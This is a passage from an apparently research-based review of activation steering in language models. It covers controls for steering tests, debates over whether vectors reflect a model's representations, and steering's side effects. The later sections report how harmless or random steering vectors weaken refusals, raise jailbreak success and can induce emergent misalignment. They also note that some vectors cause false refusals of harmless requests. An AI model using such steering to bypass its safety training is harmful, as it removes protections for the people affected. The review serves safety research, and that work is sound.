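Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built such a test in *SteerCheck* and preregistered it, fixing the comparisons and pass marks before they saw the results. Their main test used Qwen3-14B and a contrastive activation addition vector meant to make the model less sycophantic.

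### Matching the dose on neutral text

Researchers often use random vectors of the same length as the steering vector as a control. This is a poor way to match the dose, because a model is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. A random vector may look ineffective only because it hardly disturbs the model.

Luo and colleagues instead matched vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour being tested. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

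KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log[p(t) / q(t)]

The sum runs over every possible next token t. The original model gives that token the probability p(t), and the steered model gives it q(t). If the original model gives two words a probability of 50% each and the steered model gives them 71% and 29%, the divergence is about 0.10. The budget for a direction v at strength c is the average over neutral prompts x:

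κ = E[KL(p(· | x) ‖ p_cv(· | x))]

Here p_cv means the probabilities after adding c times v. For each vector, the team adjusted the strength until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. They never used the sycophancy questions to set the strength, so they could not choose a value that happened to favour one vector.

For small changes, κ is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where vᵀFv measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement along v. If the model is four times as sensitive to one direction as to another by this measure, the first needs only half the strength c to produce the same κ. With κ fixed, a vector can have a larger effect on sycophancy only by pointing in a more relevant direction. The match depends on the choice of neutral prompts, and two vectors that disturb those equally may disturb other text by different amounts.

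### Three kinds of comparison vector

At this dose, the anti-sycophancy vector raised the score for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 across 128 test questions. Luo and colleagues compared the vector with 320 vectors from each of three families.

- Random directions point anywhere in activation space.
- Directions from the main activation subspace are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations vary most.
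- Shuffled-label vectors come from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but a coin toss decides for each pair which answer counts as showing the behaviour.

The shuffled-label vectors were meant to be the hardest comparison. They are calculated in the same way as the steering vector, from examples with the same topics and wording. The only difference is that the examples are no longer consistently linked to the intended behaviour.

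| Comparison family | Effect at its 95th percentile | Vectors that beat the real one | Corrected p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25% |

The real vector had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions, but the random directions also had an average effect of 1.12, about 26% of the real vector's 4.23. Disturbing the model in almost any direction made it somewhat less sycophantic on these questions, so without a control, researchers would have attributed the whole 4.23 to the vector.

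The preregistered test of the average effect required a p-value below 0.01 against each family. If k of the 320 comparison vectors do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k)/321. With k = 0 this is 0.0031, or 0.0093 after correction for three comparisons. For the shuffled labels k was 4, which gives 0.0156. The correction leaves the largest of the three p-values unchanged, so the effect failed the test against shuffled labels, though it would have passed with k = 2.

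Luo and colleagues separately tested the questions on which steering worked worst. For each vector, they took the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, roughly the fifth percentile. The real vector's value was −1.5, so it moved at least seven questions clearly the wrong way, and it failed this test against all three families. They had not established how large an advantage had to be for the test to detect it, so the failure doesn't show that the vector has no advantage. The result is consistent with the reversals that Tan and colleagues found.

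### Why shuffled vectors can still point the intended way

Tossing a coin for each pair removes the intended direction only on average. A shuffled vector is as likely to point against the original as along it, but any single shuffled vector may still point strongly one way or the other.

Suppose 100 pairs all had the same difference, d. If the coin kept 54 pairs as they were and reversed 46, the average would be 0.08d, which is much shorter than the original vector but points in the same direction. Matching the dose on neutral text would then scale it back up until it had the same effect as the original. Nearly half of all shuffles would reproduce the original vector this way, so the original could never pass the test, however well it worked.

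Real pairs agree only partly, so the problem is less extreme. Luo and colleagues showed that the typical cosine between shuffled vectors and the original, measured by its standard deviation, is roughly

A = √(mean of (dᵢ · v̂)²) / √(mean of ‖dᵢ‖²)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, and v̂ is the real steering vector scaled to length 1. A is the typical size of the part of each difference that lies along the steering vector, relative to the typical size of the whole difference. A doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. For this vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. For random directions, the standard deviation was 0.014.

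A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one. The four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they pointed in much the same direction. The real vector still failed the preregistered test, but this shows only that the test could not separate it from other vectors built from the same pairs, not that the labels made no difference. Braun and colleagues linked agreement between pairs to reliable steering, but that agreement also makes this control harder to beat.

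Luo and colleagues also tested how much the exact direction matters by grouping all 960 comparison vectors by their cosine with the real vector. Those with a cosine near 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees, had 73% of its effect on average. The figure was 85% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.9. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so direction matters, but many quite different directions would produce most of the effect. This may be why Braun and colleagues got similar results from different training prompts, even though some of the resulting vectors had a cosine of only 0.07. Luo and colleagues measured this pattern for only one behaviour, in one layer of one model, and had not planned the analysis in advance.

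### A vector that passed

Failing the tests would mean little if no vector could pass them all, so Luo and colleagues ran a positive control. They used a vector that makes the model continue English text in French, an effect that ought to be easy to detect, and tested it with 512 test items and 999 comparison vectors from each family.

The language vector passed every test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which come from different companies. In Qwen it raised the score by 12.5 on average, and the fifth percentile (the 26th-lowest of the 512 effects) was +7.2. A vector meant to make text less toxic passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen, where the fifth percentile was slightly negative.

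However, the team tested these vectors against a different kind of shuffle, reversing exactly eight pairs in every block of 16 rather than tossing a coin for each pair. If all the pairs had the same difference, the reversed pairs would cancel the others exactly, leaving nothing of the original direction. This control is therefore probably easier for a consistent vector to outperform. The French result shows that a steering vector can pass a strict test of both its average and its worst effects, but not that a good anti-sycophancy vector would have passed the test with the original shuffle.

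The three passes also depended on the test's assumption that either order within a pair would be equally likely without a real effect. None remained secure when Luo and colleagues allowed the odds to be 1.1 to 1 instead of even.

### From test scores to better answers

Luo and colleagues repeated the anti-sycophancy test on 1,024 new factual claims, with vectors built from a separate set of claims. In Qwen, the score for the correct answer rose by 0.37, but the model did not choose the correct answer detectably more often. The DeepSeek vector failed on both measures, and in Gemma 3 the score fell slightly.

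They then tested Qwen and DeepSeek on 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A less sycophantic model should correct the first user and agree with the second. When the user was wrong, the score for the correct answer rose in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it fell by more than the allowed margin in three of the four. In those three, the vector seems to have made the model more likely to contradict users whether or not they were right. The training examples may have contributed, because the intended answer always began with "No" and the other always began with "Yes".

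A study that tested only cases where the user was wrong would have counted all four results as successes. Even in the one that passed, steering raised Qwen's average score in those cases but reduced its number of correct choices from 51 of 64 to 50.

Three people rated the written answers without knowing which vector, if any, had produced each one. With DeepSeek's vector, which had done badly on the scores, 11 more of the 64 answers to mistaken users were factually correct, and answers to users who were right did not get worse. With Qwen's vector, which had done better on the scores, only one more answer was correct. Neither measure could therefore safely replace the other. Nearly all of the answers hit a limit of 64 tokens, so these results may not apply to longer ones.

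### Checking the automatic judge

People cannot rate the hundreds of thousands of answers that the comparison vectors produce, so researchers usually have another AI model do it. Luo and colleagues checked their judge, a version of Gemma 3, against the human ratings. They had required a score of at least 0.80 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common categories equal weight. The judge scored 0.56 overall and zero on at least one important category.

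The three human raters agreed almost perfectly, so disagreement among them cannot explain the judge's low score. They classed 83% of the answers as factually correct, so mistakes in the rare categories lowered the score a great deal. Those categories matter because they include the false and mixed answers that a good vector should prevent. The team still reported the judge's 246,528 labels but did not use them to decide whether a vector had passed.

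Hiding which vector produced an answer prevents a judge from deliberately favouring one vector, but it doesn't correct the judge's consistent errors. If the judge is wrong equally often about all vectors, real differences between them usually look smaller. It is worse if the judge misreads a style that one vector produces more than others, because this can create a false difference or hide a real one.

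Jørgensen and Hansen found similar mistakes in AxBench, where the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to text that was plainly about the concept. They also had a small group of students rate some of the texts, and the students tended to give higher scores than the judge. The students' ratings showed no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. In AxBench, prompting scored 0.894 and a difference of means scored 0.239, a gap that is probably too large for such mistakes to explain. The mistakes could more easily change the order of the weaker methods, several of which scored within a few hundredths of each other.

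## Whether successful steering shows how a model represents a concept

Even if adding a vector reliably makes a model continue English text in French, this does not show that the model represents French as that direction or uses it whenever it writes French. The model may never add that vector by itself. Successful brain stimulation also leaves the mechanism uncertain. Researchers first attributed improvement in depressed patients to quieted grey matter and later to activated fibres.

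### The linear representation hypothesis

Arguments that successful steering shows how a model represents a concept usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts in a network correspond to directions in activation space. Hewitt quotes a two-part version from July 2024 by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic.

- **Composition as addition.** Features combine by adding their vectors. The activation for feedback in an informal style contains a vector for feedback plus a vector for informality.
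- **Intensity as scaling.** The length of a feature's vector reflects how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is. If a text may or may not be about Monday, the model adds a shorter Monday vector.

Together they describe an activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its intensity, as a sparse autoencoder does. If this description were correct and a steering vector pointed along one concept's direction, adding the vector would raise that concept's intensity and leave the others unchanged. A researcher would then know what the intervention had done inside the model as well as to its answer.

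Considerable evidence supports some version of the linear representation hypothesis. Simple linear classifiers can often detect a concept in a model's activations, and adding a vector to the activations often steers the model as intended. There are known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a ring, though a linear classifier can still tell them apart. The strong form of the hypothesis holds that all features are linear, and the weak form that only some are. The weak form gives little support for treating a particular steering vector as the model's representation of a concept, unless there is reason to think that the vector's direction is one of the linear features.

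### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt challenged both parts of Olah's version with experiments, published in November 2026, that used common language models and ordinary steering goals. One goal was to make the model write with negative sentiment, for example when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt trained the vectors by gradient descent to make the desired responses more likely, with a KL divergence penalty.

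Hewitt tested whether scaling a steering vector changes the intensity of a concept by training a single direction and four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model for only one of four tasks. If the direction represented one concept, a greater strength should have produced more of that concept rather than a different behaviour.

Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered the model for a different task, to test whether adding vectors combines their effects. If so, adding both would have produced a mixture of the two behaviours, but the sum steered the model for an unrelated third task.

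These results would be possible even if the model's own features were perfectly linear. Suppose three concepts each have a direction, their intensities add exactly as they should under the hypothesis, and the answer expresses only the strongest concept. One vector contains the three concepts in the amounts (1, 0, 0.8), and another contains (0, 1, 0.8). Used alone, the first steers toward concept 1 and the second toward concept 2. Their sum is (1, 1, 1.6), which steers toward concept 3. Competition between concepts can also make the outcome depend on steering strength, if some concepts need stronger steering to have any effect but then grow faster.

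Nobody has shown that this happened in Hewitt's models. The example shows only that the experiments don't settle whether the models have linear features, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But the experiments are strong evidence against naming a vector after its effect. A researcher who tested only the vector (1, 0, 0.8) would call it "concept 1" without knowing that a single addition to it could produce a different effect.

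### Whether trained vectors are unnatural

One objection is that gradient descent will find strange vectors if someone optimizes for them. An activation has thousands of numbers, so there is plenty of room for a direction that has four unrelated effects. Such a direction might have nothing to do with the features the model learned, whereas a difference of means or a sparse autoencoder feature at least comes from activations on real text.

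Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural. An average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

I think the reply is half right. Averaging doesn't guarantee a natural vector, since a difference of means can point largely towards an incidental topic. But better steering is not evidence that a vector is natural, because training selects vectors only for their effect. Hewitt also searched for vectors with these unusual properties, so the experiments prove that such vectors exist but don't show that an ordinary steering vector is likely to be one.

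Other work also gives reason to doubt that a trained vector is the model's own representation. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained steering vectors for the same task several times and got different directions each time, though the positions in the model where the vectors changed most in length were more consistent. If many directions have the same effect, the success of one can't show that the model normally uses it.

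In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla compared steering vectors with sparse autoencoder features for 950 concepts in a small Gemma 2 model, breaking each vector down into features and checking whether the matching concept was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, for all four steering methods and all five layers. Trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors computed without training seemed to match the autoencoder better, but mainly through features for formatting and syntax.

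This failure is striking, but it is evidence against the steering vectors only if the autoencoder's features are the right standard. Those features often steer poorly too, so the mismatch could come from a flaw in the autoencoder. One would also expect a mismatch if the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for producing it.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

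Researchers had already encountered a similar problem with facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP layer so that a model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They chose the layer with causal tracing, which estimates where a model carries a fact.

In causal tracing, a researcher adds random noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly. In one example, noise on the words "The Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings back the right answer, those layers presumably carry the information.

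Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits to a fact work best in the layers that carry it, and found that tracing the fact to those layers barely helped predict an edit's success. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, which the editing method ROME changes by default, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

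ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, yet tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share explained.

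Causal tracing had correctly identified the last token of the subject as an important place, and editing there works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues therefore did not dismiss the method, but concluded that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions. A model builds up information over many layers, so a change in one layer may override what several others contribute.

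Later work supports this explanation and makes it more specific. Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. On this account, the fact is still readable, but it is spread out rather than stored in a single layer. In a companion post, they report that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

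### A working intervention that bypasses the normal route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers a more troubling explanation of why an edit can work in the wrong place. In this paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one prompt and replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt. If the answer changes to match the other prompt, the replaced part seems to carry the relevant information. The researcher can also patch a single direction v of length 1:

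h′ = h + (p′ − p)v

Here p is the position of the original activation along v, and p′ is the position of the activation from the other prompt.

Makelov and colleagues illustrated the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three internal numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. The output therefore comes entirely from the third.

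Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5 along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The patch adds 2 to the first and second numbers, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third number is unchanged. The patch uses information from the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which the network otherwise never uses.

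Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John visit a shop, John then hands some milk to someone, and the model has to predict that person's name. The model predicts the right answer, "Mary", partly from information about which name came first. They trained a direction in the MLP at layer 8 to reverse this information, although earlier research had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP increased the preference by 8%.

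The same mechanism can explain the results of Hase and colleagues. In a larger GPT-2 model, Makelov and colleagues showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 were nearly equivalent to interventions on one direction. These interventions lost almost all their effect without the disconnected part. An edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that did not hold the fact.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

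Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Several of them had developed the training method that found the direction, and they regard such directions as real facts about the geometry of a network.

Their best argument uses the same tiny network. The third number obviously carries the signal, so its direction, (0, 0, 1), should pass any sensible test. But that direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching only the second part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine would fail the removal test.

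Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while they often saw rates around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, since several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer and one part alone may be unable to change it.

The reply shows that the removal test is not enough by itself. It weakens the finding about GPT-2 less, because that finding is also supported by the failure of the whole-MLP patch and by earlier work on how the model does the task. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned. The MLP may still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be common.

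Steering can run into the problem more easily than patching, because it adds a fixed amount and needs no information from another prompt. In the tiny network, adding 1 to the dormant second number raises the output by 2, and a researcher might think that the network represents its input there. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers pass on at a given token goes through it. Most steering already works there, which makes a bypass less likely, but strong steering could still activate a direction that ordinary text leaves dormant.

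### Neurons that act as their descriptions predict

A steering effect is stronger evidence of how a model represents a concept when the steering direction is part of the model itself. A neuron's output vector, for example, is learned in training rather than found by searching for a steering effect. Its contribution to the residual stream is exactly linear, although later layers may respond to it nonlinearly.

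Researchers usually distrusted neurons as units of explanation because of superposition, the theory that a network has more concepts than neurons and so represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Recent studies give more reason to use neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described with about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

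In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others.

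The team also used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. The descriptions evidently capture much of what matters for the model's output, at least when a neuron is strongly active.

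These tests concern a neuron's normal activity, not the effect of increasing it. The evidence on steering comes from Shone and Dunlap, who worked with Anthropic and found that steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained vectors. Their result is better evidence about representation than a trained vector can give, because the neurons were described before the steering and its effects confirmed the descriptions. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that each output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

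Nick Cammarata of Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, much of which came from an image model called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, which seems right. Some neurons do have several roles, and even a well-described neuron may act differently on untried prompts.

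### Reading a concept and writing it

A direction can be good for detecting a concept and poor for producing it, even in a perfectly linear model. Researchers detect a concept by measuring how far an activation lies along a direction, and they try to produce it by adding a direction to the activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Concept A adds (1, 1) and concept B adds (0, 1). The first number alone measures A exactly, because B doesn't affect it, so the best direction for reading A is (1, 0). But adding (1, 0) adds A and subtracts B, since (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). To add A without changing B, a researcher has to add (1, 1).

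A neuron in Llama 3.1 shows the difference. It makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap point out that an automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron has a simple effect on the output even though the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. In their tests, neurons were also worse at detecting concepts in text than at steering the output, usually detecting harmful text less reliably than trained classifiers did.

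Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two learned features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words, but take part in different computations. When researchers suppressed the first, the model's answer about the colour of grass changed from green to red. Suppressing the second did not change that answer. The second feature connected to later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the hexadecimal code for green.

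Predicting such differences remains hard. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked which one in each group would steer the answer to a given prompt. They scored its rankings from 0 for perfect to 1 for worst, so guessing would average 0.5. With examples of the text that activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. The score improved to 0.381 when it was also told which later features each one connects to, and to 0.355 when the words that each feature promotes were added. Better descriptions of activations, such as those in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), mainly help researchers interpret activations, and a good interpretation of a direction doesn't guarantee that steering along it will work.

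### What a steering success supports

A well-controlled steering result supports the causal claim that adding a particular vector, at a particular layer and strength, changes a particular behaviour on prompts like the ones tested. That claim can be very useful, but it doesn't extend to twice the strength, to a combination with another vector or to a different kind of prompt, as Hewitt's experiments show. A failed steering attempt also doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when a researcher disturbs the part normally responsible.

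A claim about mechanism needs evidence from the model's ordinary activity. Activation along the direction should vary with the concept on normal text, and changes within the normal range should affect the answer. Reducing that activation should weaken the behaviour when it arises without steering. *J-Space* also requires evidence that the model uses the same representation across different contexts and operations, which a test on one kind of prompt cannot provide.

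Makelov and colleagues came close to this standard with another direction in GPT-2 Small, this time in the residual stream. It clearly separated sentences by which name came first. Patching it changed the model's answer 74.8% of the time, and most of the effect remained when they removed the part that the relevant later attention heads cannot read. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one those heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also identified the earlier heads that write to the direction they found, so they could explain how the information enters the residual stream and how the model uses it to choose a name.

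This work was much easier because the model was small, the information had only two possible values, and other researchers had already worked out which attention heads do the task. Researchers who make a vector for honesty or sycophancy in a large model usually have none of these advantages, and they name the vector after what they were trying to change.

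## Dose, side effects and resistance

Researchers can use a steering vector without knowing what it represents, but they have to find a suitable strength by trial and error, as doctors do with a brain implant. An intervention has a usable range only if the intended effect appears at a lower strength than the first unacceptable side effect. Most steering vectors that work at all seem to have such a range when researchers measure only the intended behaviour and the quality of the text, but tests of other behaviour show that some side effects begin well within that range.

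### Dose in the brain

When the Toronto team tested electrodes in the first six depressed patients, they raised the voltage in steps of about one volt, up to nine volts if the patient could tolerate it. Very weak stimulation had no effect. Above seven volts, all six patients had side effects such as lightheadedness and slowed movement and thinking. Mayberg and colleagues report an average setting of four volts after six months.

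Voltage is only one part of the dose. Ramasubbu, Lang and Kiss (2018), in *Dosing of Electrical Parameters in Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Intractable Depression*, explain that the charge in each pulse is the current multiplied by the length of the pulse. Dividing this by the electrode's surface area gives the charge density. The failed subcallosal trial started at 4 milliamps, with pulses of 91 millionths of a second and an electrode surface of about 0.06 cm²:

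4 mA × 91 µs / 0.06 cm² ≈ 6 µC/cm²

The trial's maximum of 8 milliamps doubles this to about 12 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Ramasubbu and colleagues had set a limit of 30 in their own small study, so the trial's doctors stayed well below a level that other researchers considered acceptable. A larger charge activates nerve fibres further from the electrode, which can increase both the benefit and the side effects.

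Nobody knows which dose works best for depression. Ramasubbu and colleagues reviewed about 30 reports and found no significant difference between the average settings of patients who responded and those who did not. In a study of 11 patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, responders received 6.8 volts on average and the others 7.1. This is weak evidence that dose is unimportant, because doctors usually raise the voltage when a patient fails to improve, which could hide a real benefit from higher doses. The team that ran the study also noticed that symptoms took two to four weeks to change after a change in settings, which makes it hard to find the best dose by trial.

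Some mood side effects look like too much of the intended effect. In the Dutch trial, three of the 25 patients had brief episodes of mania or hypomania, states of abnormally high mood and energy. Eight had milder signs, such as talking too much or having an increased sex drive. These all went away when doctors adjusted the stimulation.

In Parkinson's disease, a treatment meant to improve movement can also change mood. Ramasubbu and colleagues describe a study of 27 patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, in which patients on higher voltages had worse depression scores. The voltage may not have caused the difference, because doctors had probably chosen it to control movement, and patients with more severe disease may have needed higher voltages. Average depression scores had improved three months after surgery, compared with those of patients on medication alone. Doctors have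 also reported compulsive gambling and other impulsive behaviour in some patients after this operation. Parkinson's drugs can cause the same behaviour, and doctors often change the drugs after surgery, so it is difficult to tell how much the stimulation contributes.

### The usable range in a model

In models, researchers can map the range much faster. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to three models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects. They set the strength as a multiple of the typical length of an activation at the layer where they added the vector. Llama 3.1 lost less than 1% of its accuracy at a strength of 0.75. The scores of Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 began to fall noticeably above about 0.5.

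The range also varies between vectors in the same model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the question. Using the same strength for every feature turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others, so they set each feature's strength separately, at a level where the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

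### Random and harmless vectors that weaken refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and steering for an unrelated purpose can interfere with this training. Korznikov and colleagues gave three models 100 harmful requests, all of which they refused without steering. The researchers repeated the requests with 1,000 random vectors, at strengths that had little effect on MMLU. On average, Llama complied with 4.6% of the requests and Qwen with 3.8%. An AI judge labelled the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe, so gibberish does not explain the result. When people checked the judge's work, 94% of the answers it had labelled harmful were harmful.

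Sparse autoencoder features had a similar effect in Llama. Each feature has a label that suggests a specific use, but features with harmless labels were about as risky as random directions. A feature for Portuguese, for example, made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a harmful request that it normally refused. Of the 1,000 features tested, 817 led to compliance with at least one of the 100 requests. The count is less alarming than it sounds, because at the average compliance rate of 4.6%, about 99% of features would have at least one failure if failures were spread evenly and at random.

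Vectors from contrastive activation addition can have much larger effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models. With plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers reworded the requests using simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), steering raised that share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector.

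A trait's name was a poor guide to its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models more willing to comply, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them refuse more. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and a refusal direction predicted the effect better. The researchers computed the refusal direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Steering weakened refusals when the vector pointed against this direction and strengthened them when it pointed along it.

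For one kind of jailbreak, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, which had 3 billion parameters. Judging by the reported statistics, the researchers had only about nine vectors per model, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Still, the same pattern in five models is unlikely to be a coincidence.

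A vector that strengthens refusals can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues found many more of these false refusals when they steered Qwen models towards opposition to LGBTQ rights. Steering towards self-awareness made false refusals rarer, but it also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The same vector can therefore seem to make a model better or more dangerous, depending on whether researchers test it on harmless or harmful requests.

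*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded substantially more often when a model was steered with vectors meant to make it more compliant or to make it write in JSON, a standard data format, even though the vectors were learned from harmless examples. Steering made the model less likely to begin its answer with a refusal and shifted its activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones.

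### Removing part of the safety cost

To test whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted from each steering vector its component along that direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in unsafe answers by only about 15 to 25%.

Refusal may depend on several directions, so removing one would leave the others. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector into something that affects refusal. Korznikov and colleagues' results are consistent with more than one cause, because the harmful features they checked had almost no overlap with a known refusal direction.

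In an August 2026 follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment*, Li and Kasneci had much more success by learning which direction to remove. They again subtracted one component from each steering vector, but they adjusted its direction by gradient descent, rather than fixing it in advance, so that the steered model kept its usual probability of refusing harmful requests. They also constrained the training to keep the model's answers on the intended behaviour close to those from the original vector, and to avoid increasing refusals of harmless requests. After the subtraction, they scaled the vector back to its original length.

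The researchers tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three behaviours and seven ways of wording the requests. Three of those wordings used jailbreak methods that they had not used in training.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
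|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors had 105% of the original vectors' intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 88% in the larger one and 113% in Llama. The rate of false refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, it was at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered model's.

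These results are good evidence that much of the loss of safety is avoidable, but they don't show that a vector separates cleanly into a harmful part and a useful part. In both Qwen models, harmful requests succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than without steering. The correction therefore probably both stopped the vectors from weakening refusal and made them strengthen it, which the training method allowed.

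The two limits were also essential. Without them, false refusals in one Llama test rose by 50 percentage points, and the intended effect reversed because the model refused to answer most questions. In a Qwen test, removing two learned directions instead of one cut the intended effect by more than half. Li and Kasneci chose their three main behaviours because those behaviours respond well to steering, and a weaker effect might be harder to preserve.

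### Broad misalignment from a narrow task

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues showed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that a steering vector can produce a similar result without changing the model's weights. They computed vectors from the difference between a model's activations before and after such fine-tuning.

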